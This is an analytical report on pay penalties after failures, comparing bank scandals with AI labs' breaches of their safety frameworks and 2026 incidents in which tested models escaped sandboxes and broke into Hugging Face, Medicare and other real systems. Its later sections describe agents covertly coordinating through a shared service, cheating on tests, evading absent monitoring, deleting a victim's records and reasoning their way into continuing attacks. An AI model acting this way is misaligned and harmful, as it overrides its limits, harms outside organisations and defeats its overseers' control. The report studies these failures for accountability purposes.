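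The directors blamed poor management, doubtful competence and a long failure to act on known risks. They found no fraud, illegal conduct or ill intent, so a scheme limited to fraud or deliberate misconduct might have recovered nothing. Under the PRA's wording, the case fits a material failure of risk management, and some individual decisions could count as material errors.

Regulators imposed penalties in July 2023, after UBS had taken over the bank. The Federal Reserve (2023) announced a fine of $268.5 million, and the PRA fined two UK subsidiaries £87 million, its largest fine up to then, according to the Bank of England. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, opened proceedings against one unnamed former manager and ordered UBS to follow certain rules on bonuses (FINMA, *Archegos*, 2023).

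### Whether penalties followed the loss or the publicity

| | JPMorgan | Wells Fargo | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear warning signs | January 2012 | December 2013 at the latest | Spring 2020 |
| Failure becomes public | May 2012 | September 2016 | March 2021 |
| First pay penalty announced | July 2012 | September 2016 | April 2021 |
| Investigation published | January 2013 | April 2017 | July 2021 |
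| Most senior executive to lose pay | Chief executive | Chief executive | Chief executive, with the whole Executive Board |

In each case, the bank imposed its first penalty within about two months of the failure becoming public, although the warning signs were by then between four months and nearly three years old. At JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, the large losses and the publicity arrived almost together, so the timing is weak evidence of which of them the boards were responding to.

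The Wells Fargo case is more informative. The bank's records had shown the misconduct for years, and it had dismissed thousands of junior employees for it, but the public didn't find out until September 2016. The $185 million settlement was small for a bank of its size, yet within three weeks the two executives had lost $60 million. Publicity is the better explanation for these penalties, although if the directors really had not known about the dismissals, they also first learned the facts from the settlement.

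The amounts were not proportional to the losses either. Credit Suisse lost about thirty times as much on Archegos as Wells Fargo paid in its settlement, but the $70 million it took from 23 people was less than half of Wells Fargo's total. Adding the CHF 40.8 million in withdrawn awards still leaves Credit Suisse below that total. One reason could be that Wells Fargo's failure harmed customers, while Credit Suisse bore the Archegos loss itself. Another could be that a bank can cancel only what people still hold, and Stumpf and Tolstedt held very large amounts of shares and options. The same limit would apply at an AI lab, where two people equally to blame might hold unvested equity worth very different amounts.

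A process trigger could have prompted earlier pay reviews, because both JPMorgan and Credit Suisse had written records of breached limits months before they had large losses to report. A rule requiring a pay review after, say, thirty days in breach would have started one at Credit Suisse by the summer of 2020. It could also have produced many pointless reviews, and reviews that happen too often soon become a formality. The investigators noted that breaches of the exposure limit were meant to be rare, but staff had stopped trusting the measure.

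### Who paid, and who had spoken up

All three chief executives lost pay, but for different reasons and with different consequences. Dimon lost half a year's pay because he was in charge, and he kept his job. Stumpf forfeited about $41 million while still chief executive, before the board had any findings, and another $28 million after he had left, based on findings about his own conduct. Credit Suisse's Thomas Gottstein stayed on, but his pay for 2021 fell 43% to CHF 3.8 million, and Executive Board bonuses fell 64%, according to Reuters' *Credit Suisse cuts top executives' bonuses 64% for torrid 2021* (2022). The bank attributed the cuts to leadership accountability, but it had also made a loss that year and been through a second scandal, over investment funds that financed companies' supply chains.

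Boards seem to find it easier to penalize top executives by cutting bonuses than by using malus or clawback. A cut needs no finding of personal fault, and the board can present it as part of the ordinary yearly pay decision. Only Wells Fargo took a chief executive's past awards. JPMorgan applied its harshest terms to the people closest to the trades, and Credit Suisse dealt with its Executive Board as a group before investigating anyone. This suggests that a lab relying only on fault-based malus could leave its most senior people without a penalty, unless it also reserves the right to cut their current pay.

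Credit Suisse cut its group bonus pool for 2021 by 32%, from CHF 2,949 million to CHF 2,000 million, over Archegos and the supply chain funds, the bank reported. Most of the staff who shared that pool had nothing to do with either failure. Penalizing them also cost the bank money. It offered senior employees about CHF 800 million in upfront cash and a one-time share award worth CHF 497 million, tied to later financial goals, according to *Credit Suisse sweetens deal for senior bankers* (2022). Gottstein explained that the bank had to stay competitive on pay.

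Credit Suisse also punished staff in control functions, whose job was to check the business. It dismissed people from both the business and the risk department and imposed monetary penalties on several of those involved. Lara Warner, its chief risk and compliance officer, left on 6 April, according to Credit Suisse's *Board of Directors announces adjusted proposals for the 2021 Annual General Meeting* (2021). The investigators held that the business was ultimately responsible for the loss but that the risk department had made it possible by adopting the business's excuses. They also found that each analyst had to cover a growing number of clients, which makes some of those penalties harder to judge, because an analyst who misses a problem because she is overworked has a better defence than one who notices it and does nothing.

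At JPMorgan, the investment office's finance chief resigned, while the bank's chief financial officer, Doug Braunstein, stepped down and became a vice chairman, according to the publication CFO. At Wells Fargo, the eight executives who lost bonuses included the chief risk officer, but a regulator, the OCC, later brought charges against the retail bank's former risk officer and the former chief auditor.

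The published record contains the least information about people who had raised concerns. Credit Suisse said it had praised ("called out") some individuals for acting in the bank's best interest, but it gave no names and mentioned no reward. The Federal Reserve found that staff had repeatedly reported warning signs to several levels of management, but the head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer recalled first hearing about Archegos on 24 March 2021, two days before the default.

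It is not publicly known whether the analyst who complained in September 2020 lost pay. His case would be awkward for any board, because he reported the danger while his department went on approving payments to the client. JPMorgan's account of its pay decisions does not mention anyone who had warned of the risk. There is evidence that Wells Fargo punished a manager for raising concerns. The bank dismissed him in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud by colleagues. In April 2017, a week before the directors published their report, the US Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay him about $5.4 million. The bank disputed the order, and the case was separate from the board's investigation.

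### The objection that boards acted only under pressure

Critics of all three investigations doubted that boards and managers would judge themselves honestly. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the report an inside job. He cited the task force's description of its views on Dimon as "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached". The head of the task force was one of Dimon's senior executives. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that the directors had largely ignored their own part in the scandal. A week before the Wells Fargo report appeared, the adviser Institutional Shareholder Services had suggested that investors vote against 12 of the bank's 15 directors.

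*Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a 2022 Risk.net commentary, argues that law firms have a conflict of interest when the bank under investigation is paying them. US rules required the board or chief executive of the units that held the trades to review quarterly risk reports, and the commentary objects that the investigators never addressed that duty. At the 2022 annual meeting, shareholders voted against releasing executives and directors from legal liability.

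The timing also supports the critics, since none of the three boards penalised an executive before the failure became public. Stumpf first forfeited pay a week after senators questioned him in public. JPMorgan announced Dimon's pay two days after two regulators issued orders over the same losses. Credit Suisse published its proposed bonuses on 18 March 2021 and withdrew them less than three weeks later, shortly before shareholders were due to vote on them.

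Outside pressure may explain why the boards started, but they went further than outsiders had forced them to. Wells Fargo's directors took another $75 million in the second round, nearly three years before the OCC settled with Stumpf. Credit Suisse penalised 23 people without any finding of illegality, two years before the regulators finished their work. If either board had waited for a regulator to establish the facts, more awards would have vested in the meantime.

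Three famous cases are also a poor sample for this question. They are well documented because they were scandals, so they would not include a case where a board quietly cut someone's pay after a near miss. There is some sign that quieter cases exist. The PRA found that no senior manager lost pay in 80% of the risk events that led to malus. This implies that UK banks apply malus to a fair number of events, few of which can have been as public as these three. The finding also implies that penalties tend to stop below senior management when nobody outside the bank is watching.

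An AI lab would face less pressure of this kind, because a skipped evaluation doesn't appear in its accounts the way a $5.5 billion loss has to appear in a bank's. Unless the lab's scheme requires someone to report the lapse to the board, the directors could say that nobody had told them, as Wells Fargo's directors did.

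## Reported breaches of AI labs' own safety commitments

Most of what the public knows about broken safety commitments at AI labs comes from outsiders who compare a lab's safety framework with what the lab later published about a model. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks these frameworks, has made most of the recent allegations. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* sets out the group's case against OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. Most of the evidence against Google and xAI therefore comes from the group making the allegations.

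Safety frameworks began as voluntary promises. Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework and follow it, and has barred them from making misleading statements about whether they comply. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Each lab still decides what its framework requires, but it can now break the law by failing to do what it wrote.

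### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity, the lower of the two danger levels in its Preparedness Framework. A model is High if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-defended systems or the discovery and use of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI had no definite proof that the model could do either, but applied the label as a precaution because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

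OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires that a model rated High in cybersecurity have safeguards against misalignment, to the framework's High standard, before "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and these safeguards should stop one that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The requirement has no further conditions.

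OpenAI did not have those safeguards fully in place. According to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), staff had been monitoring the company's internal use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not reliably prevent harm. OpenAI conceded that this was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company is supposed to show, under the framework, that its protections are sufficient.

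The Midas Project alleged that the release broke the framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI was confident it had complied. OpenAI had already defended itself in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI said the model had not demonstrated that ability.

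The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk. The column listing the required safeguards does not mention autonomy. A second table also suggests a separate response for models that have long-range autonomy and are High in any category, which is a report on misalignment safeguards. If the cyber requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add little to that response.

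Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, argued in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* that the passage was clear and that OpenAI had violated it. He reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the company's explanations and found them unconvincing. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the passage was clear.

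OpenAI's claim has some independent support, because at least one critic found the framework confusing long before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the LessWrong forum about the 2025 version, says that a High cyber rating "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards and that the role of long-range autonomy is unclear. The post also calls OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety, so its author had little reason to make excuses for the company. But the author's best guess at the framework's meaning was the same reading the Midas Project later adopted.

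Even on OpenAI's reading, its compliance depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy. The company admitted that it had no robust test for this and had relied on proxies, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal leaders who oversee the framework, agreed that the model lacked this autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the field on independent measures of autonomous work.

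Outside testers gave mixed evidence. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of work. In the security firm Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly failed to keep its reasoning coherent from one stage to the next. Both results could be right, because persisting on a hard problem and planning a whole attack are different skills.

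Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI should have treated the model as autonomous until it could show otherwise. OpenAI took that approach with the cyber rating, assuming High because it could not rule it out. But the framework does not state the same rule for long-range autonomy, so the objection points to an inconsistency more than a further breach.

OpenAI could also have accepted that the requirement applied and tried to meet it with evidence that the model could not act alone. The framework lists a "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims a lab can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI would have had to make that case in a Safeguards Report, and its tests were weak. But this defence would have relied on the framework's explicit wording on autonomy, without adding an unstated condition to the requirement.

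The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, but nobody with the authority to settle the dispute has done so. The California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. The framework commits OpenAI to "appropriate and proportional corrective action" for substantiated reports of noncompliance, but it does not mention pay. A board ruling on this case would have few facts left to establish, since OpenAI itself described the monitoring as inadequate for a Safeguards Report. The board would mostly have to decide what one line in a table meant, and whether the people who approved the release had honestly interpreted it as the company does.

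### The promise to halt at the Critical level

For models that reach Critical, the framework's higher level, OpenAI makes a stronger commitment to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

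In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes several people who believed the models had reached Critical, including Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, and Calvin. OpenAI did not answer directly when asked whether the models had reached Critical. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report.

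Johnston thought the models qualified on a plain reading, but noted that the exploits used against Hugging Face may not have covered "all severity levels", since a more serious class of flaw would give an attacker control of a computer's operating system. The second way of reaching Critical does not require exploits at every severity level. The framework gives attacks that use previously unknown flaws as an example of novel operations, and the models used at least one such flaw. The remaining dispute would be whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, a term the framework does not define.

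eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that by 19 August OpenAI had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and was preparing a new version of the framework. This went some way towards the promise. Whether it was enough depends on whether "further development" means all work on a model or only its main training, and on when the company should have concluded that the model was Critical. The 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to update its rules before any of its models reached that level.

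The incident also reopened the February dispute. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly worked on their own for days. That makes it much harder to argue that they lacked long-range autonomy, so the misalignment safeguards would apply even on OpenAI's reading. Johnston asked where those safeguards were. Judging this fairly would require knowing what protections OpenAI had in place before the incident and whether anyone there already had evidence that the models could work alone for so long.

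SB 53 might not have brought the case to light. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell the state about safety incidents only if someone is killed or injured or the harm is catastrophic. The reporting duty also excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running.

### Google's update to Gemini 3 Deep Think

Whether Google broke its commitment depends more on missing facts than on how the commitment is worded. Its Frontier Safety Framework commits it to run evaluations whenever a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with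 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google published no new risk evaluations with its Deep Think update. When the Midas Project asked about this, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations still applied. After a follow-up question, the company said it had also carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these had found the update safe to release. Google brought out Gemini 3.1 Pro one week after the update and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along, and that for seven days Google had pointed users to an evaluation of the older model.

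The inference is plausible, but the timing alone does not prove it. The higher score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a mode that spends longer on each puzzle should beat the standard model even without an update. The relevant comparison is with the previous version of Deep Think. Still, a gain can count as a "material increase in performance" without new training, and Google did not explain in its first answer why this gain fell outside the rule.

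Google's second answer raises a different problem, because the quoted commitment is to run evaluations, and Google could have kept it without publishing the results. Mowshowitz criticised the company for releasing the update with no safety discussion. That is a fair complaint about transparency, but Google may still have run the tests. Someone inside Google could probably settle most of this in a day by checking which model the product used, what tests staff ran on it and when they finished. Outsiders have had to draw inferences from a benchmark score and the date of a model card.

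### xAI's limit on lying

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its critics a number to check. The risk framework it published in August 2025 used MASK, a test of whether a model makes statements that contradict what it appears to believe. If a model lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, xAI was not to deploy it. One week later, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which scored 71.9%.

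xAI's answer was that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This would be a reasonable exception if the framework contained it, since programmers seldom ask a coding model the kinds of questions that MASK uses. But the rule as Gallagher describes it covers any model. She also argues that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a coding model, which can take actions on a computer, than in a chatbot. Either way, a company that wanted an exception could have written one the week before.

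This is the strongest of the outside allegations because the limit was numerical, the score was well above it, and xAI defended the release without claiming to have met the limit. The company later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, one percentage point below the limit. That complies with the rule, but passing can mean little when the rule allows a model to lie half the time.

xAI published its framework late. At an international summit in Seoul in 2024, the major AI companies promised to publish frameworks with risk thresholds and to keep to them. xAI's first version, in February 2025, was mostly placeholders, and the fuller version came six months after the deadline the company had accepted. The delay is clear from the dates, but how much it mattered is harder to judge because xAI's models had no thresholds to break during those months.

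### Earlier complaints about cards and testing

Before 2026, critics often complained that labs published safety documents late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card weeks later, although it had promised in 2023 to report publicly on significant new models. Google said the first release was experimental, but the public could already use the model, so calling it experimental did little to reduce any risk the card would have described. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

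OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that staff had compressed the tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The company did finish the tests, and its framework set no minimum time for them, so it would have complied with a rule that required only that the tests take place.

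In October 2024, Anthropic reported some lapses it had found when reviewing its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and in others its testers could have used standard techniques to get slightly better performance from the model. Anthropic judged that these lapses had created minimal risk at most. The late evaluations are the least disputed breach in this history and among the least serious. They are public because the company looked for its own failures and published them, which a harsh pay penalty might have discouraged.

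### Anthropic's rewritten policy

A lab can also avoid breaking a commitment by changing it. In its original policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause. In February 2026 it published version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the core commitment to pause development when it could not meet its safety thresholds.

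Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, defended the change. He said the old version had put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force it to slow down while rivals carried on. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments under that pressure. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

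Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight, because an evaluation is less reliable if the company could lose its position over an honest result. A less demanding rule might therefore produce more truthful testing. But the same reasoning would justify dropping almost any commitment once it became burdensome, and a pause was always going to be burdensome. In 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that labs would discard such policies when they became inconvenient. KQED reports that the AI Safety Index, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

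The change did not put Anthropic in breach of its earlier policy. Gallagher does not identify any model that should have triggered a pause under the old version when the new one replaced it. If there had been one, the change would look much more like Credit Suisse raising its risk limits while Archegos was over them. Without one, Anthropic openly replaced a promise that had not yet required it to do anything, and an employee who then followed version 3.0 did what the company asked.

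OpenAI's response to the Codex dispute is more of a borderline case. OpenAI said what it had intended the rule to mean in the same document that disclosed the missing safeguards, and promised to make that meaning explicit in a later version. The clarification may have been sincere, but its timing was very convenient for OpenAI. If OpenAI had published it before the release, the Midas Project could have criticised the weaker rule but would have had much less of a case that the company had broken it.

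Some frameworks specify in advance when a lab may change its safeguards. OpenAI's lets the company adjust them if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. A reviewer can check whether the company met these conditions, but a complete rewrite of the framework replaces the standard the reviewer would have used.

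Anthropic also has two documents that could be called its safety framework. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. An auditor could therefore find that Anthropic had fully complied with the Frontier Compliance Framework while departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a pay scheme referred only to "the safety framework", staff would be unsure which document they could lose shares for breaching.

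### How the cases compare

The table sorts the cases by their main difficulty. GPT-4o has no row because the complaint was about how well OpenAI tested the model, and no published rule set a standard for that.

| Category | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Clear breach | Anthropic's late evaluations, reported in 2024 | Anthropic admitted missing its own deadline by three days |
| Clear breach | xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, 2025 | It scored 71.9% against a limit of 50%, and the reported rule had no exception for coding models |
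| Disputed wording | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | OpenAI says the safeguards were required only for models with long-range autonomy; the text favours its critics |
| Disputed wording | OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical, 2026 | The definition of Critical leaves room for argument, as does "halt further development" |
| Missing facts | Google's Deep Think update, 2026 | The public cannot see which model it used or what tests Google ran, so nobody outside can tell whether earlier evaluations covered it |
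| Late compliance | Model cards for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, 2025 | Both companies published a card only after releasing the model |
| Late compliance | xAI's risk framework, 2025 | The full version came six months after the deadline |
| Changed rule | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2026 | Version 3.0 removed the pledge to pause, with no known model in breach of it at the time |

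## Incidents in which AI labs' models entered outside systems

Most of the disputes over safety frameworks concerned missing safeguards or late documents, with no known victim. In 2026, AI models also broke into outside organisations' computer systems, usually while a lab or a contractor was testing how well the models could hack. A board considering pay penalties for these incidents would start with a clearly bad outcome, as the banks did, and would have to trace it to particular people's decisions.

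### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing whether several models, working as agents for long stretches without human direction, could find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some of the models' usual protections, as is common in such tests. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

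OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice that something was wrong. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software service as a message board, and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The service crashed on 4 July. Over the next two days the security team took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the flaws it had found. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were back on the internet.

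OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board. But the team in May and the responders in June had both seen it before the tests restarted. The fault could lie with the people who saw the message board, the leaders who did not ask, or whoever designed the reporting process. OpenAI is still reviewing that process.

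OpenAI's technical report and summary, both published on 26 August, differ by one word that could matter to a pay decision. The technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the summary says they "should have". "Could" describes a missed opportunity, but "should" comes close to admitting that someone fell below the expected standard. Both versions add "with the benefit of hindsight", so a board would still have to work out how serious the signals looked at the time.

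The accounts also partly answer Johnston's July question about where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI was monitoring its models' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This suggests the lack of monitoring mattered, but OpenAI has improved the system since, so the July version might have done worse.

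Some earlier decisions that looked harmless contributed. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those. OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some agents for similar cheating. The staff who chose the tasks and designed the training therefore had some part in the result, but they probably had much less reason to foresee it than the people who handled the alerts.

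Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July.

OpenAI's summary names no employee and mentions no discipline. It describes new rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The advice on 27 June might have clearly breached that rule, but judging the on-call staff by it would be unfair because OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards.

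OpenAI also brought in three outside investigators, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending a total of six days at OpenAI to study how the models behaved. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. This period excluded the sighting in May, the advice in June and the security team's response on 5 and 6 July, so the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI's account of its staff's decisions. According to The Decoder, METR has since argued that independent investigators need to be able to interview staff.

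### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start searching its own records on 23 July. By the next day, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company told its testing partner and the affected organisations on 27 July, except one that it was still trying to reach when it disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

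The testing partner was Irregular, the security firm that had also tested GPT-5.3-Codex for OpenAI. In its exercises, a model had to break into an invented company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the invented one and reached several hundred rows of its data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

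The human failure is clearer in Anthropic's case than in OpenAI's, because someone could have checked whether the connection was closed, while OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had known about. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular and admits that both companies could have reviewed the test records more thoroughly. It has not published enough to show which company was supposed to close or check the connection. An employee would have a much better defence if Irregular had assured them in writing that the system was sealed than if they had never asked.

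Managers also decided where to concentrate the company's security work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company began a company-wide effort in April to strengthen its defences but overlooked evaluations, especially external ones. It had relied largely on the configuration of each test environment to keep models contained. By spring it was also producing training environments faster than it could vet them, and some reviewers wrongly dismissed warnings about flawed ones. Anthropic suspects that these flaws contributed to the incidents but has not proved it. If they did, a board would have to consider the reviewers' workload, as with the overstretched analysts at Credit Suisse.

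In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Its July search had missed the relevant records, which it found in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no further incidents of similar severity. In the September account, Anthropic also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked.

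Anthropic also changed its view of the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models seemed to believe that their targets were simulated. After more tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release checks had not pointed to misbehaviour this severe. A board ruling in August would probably have focused on whoever set up the tests, but by September it would also have had to consider the people who trained and audited the models.

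Anthropic's July account mentions no consequence for staff. The company wrote that, in keeping with a "blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible way to repair a system, but it gives a pay committee little evidence about individuals.

US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to Anthropic that, while it withheld the logs, nobody could test its claim that its usual safeguards would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic has since published the record of the Mythos 5 incident and signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents. METR may speak to employees, who are allowed to share confidential information, so this inquiry could examine human decisions in a way that the one at OpenAI did not. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's November report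 on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research is separate from its investigation of the hacking incidents.

Outside testers can also contribute to an incident through the way they design a test. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its own tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

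### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said the model had been searching for answers during an evaluation and had not accessed personal health records. The company discovered the breach in August while reviewing older incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It first told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breaches of Medicare and other government websites later that month.

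Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", which suggests that staff had waited until they knew more. OpenAI now intends to notify those affected immediately and is reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. Some of the delay may have been on the Australian side, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts revealed delays and worries in Canberra.

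The table shows how long each step took.

| Incident | Date of event | Lab finds its model responsible | Lab tells those affected | Public learns of the lab's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By the time of the September disclosure | September |
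| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September |

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, and Anthropic began telling the affected organisations within three days. OpenAI took at least ten days, and possibly as many as forty, to tell Medicare. That delay is easier to judge than the intrusion because people, not a model, decided when to send the email. A board would still need to know who decided, and whether OpenAI had a notification rule at the time.

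### What these incidents mean for a pay decision

The incidents in all four rows of the table would have met a trigger that applied whenever a lab's model entered an outside system without permission. Intent would be much harder to show, because none of the published accounts suggests that an employee wanted a model to attack a real organisation. The staff running the hacking tests had asked for attacks, but only inside an exercise. As at Credit Suisse, the board would have to look for carelessness instead.

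The 7 July restart at OpenAI looks like a stronger candidate for withholding deferred pay than the on-call advice ten days earlier. By then, responders knew that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service, yet the tests resumed within days and without the monitoring OpenAI used elsewhere. In defence of whoever approved the restart, the security team had blocked the flaws it knew about and reported one of them to JFrog, which makes the software. The agents then found another flaw that nobody had known about. A board would need to see the approval, including who gave it and what they had been told about the message board.

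Contractors make blame harder to divide. A lab can cut its own staff's deferred pay but not the pay of people at Irregular or JFrog. If the board ignores the contractor's share of the fault, it may penalise an employee for someone else's mistake, but excusing employees whenever a contractor was involved could let managers avoid responsibility by outsourcing the riskiest tests. Anthropic has since asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment has no internet access, unless the test needs it, and to state what is off limits. An employee who knowingly let a test begin without that check would now be much easier to judge than one who did so in April.

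Government investigations may uncover more facts. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies but had not said whether it had found any violation. In October it issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the subpoenas seek marketing material and documents on security incidents and safeguards, and the agency reportedly also plans to question top executives. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before the subpoenas became public, alleging that it violated consumer protection law.

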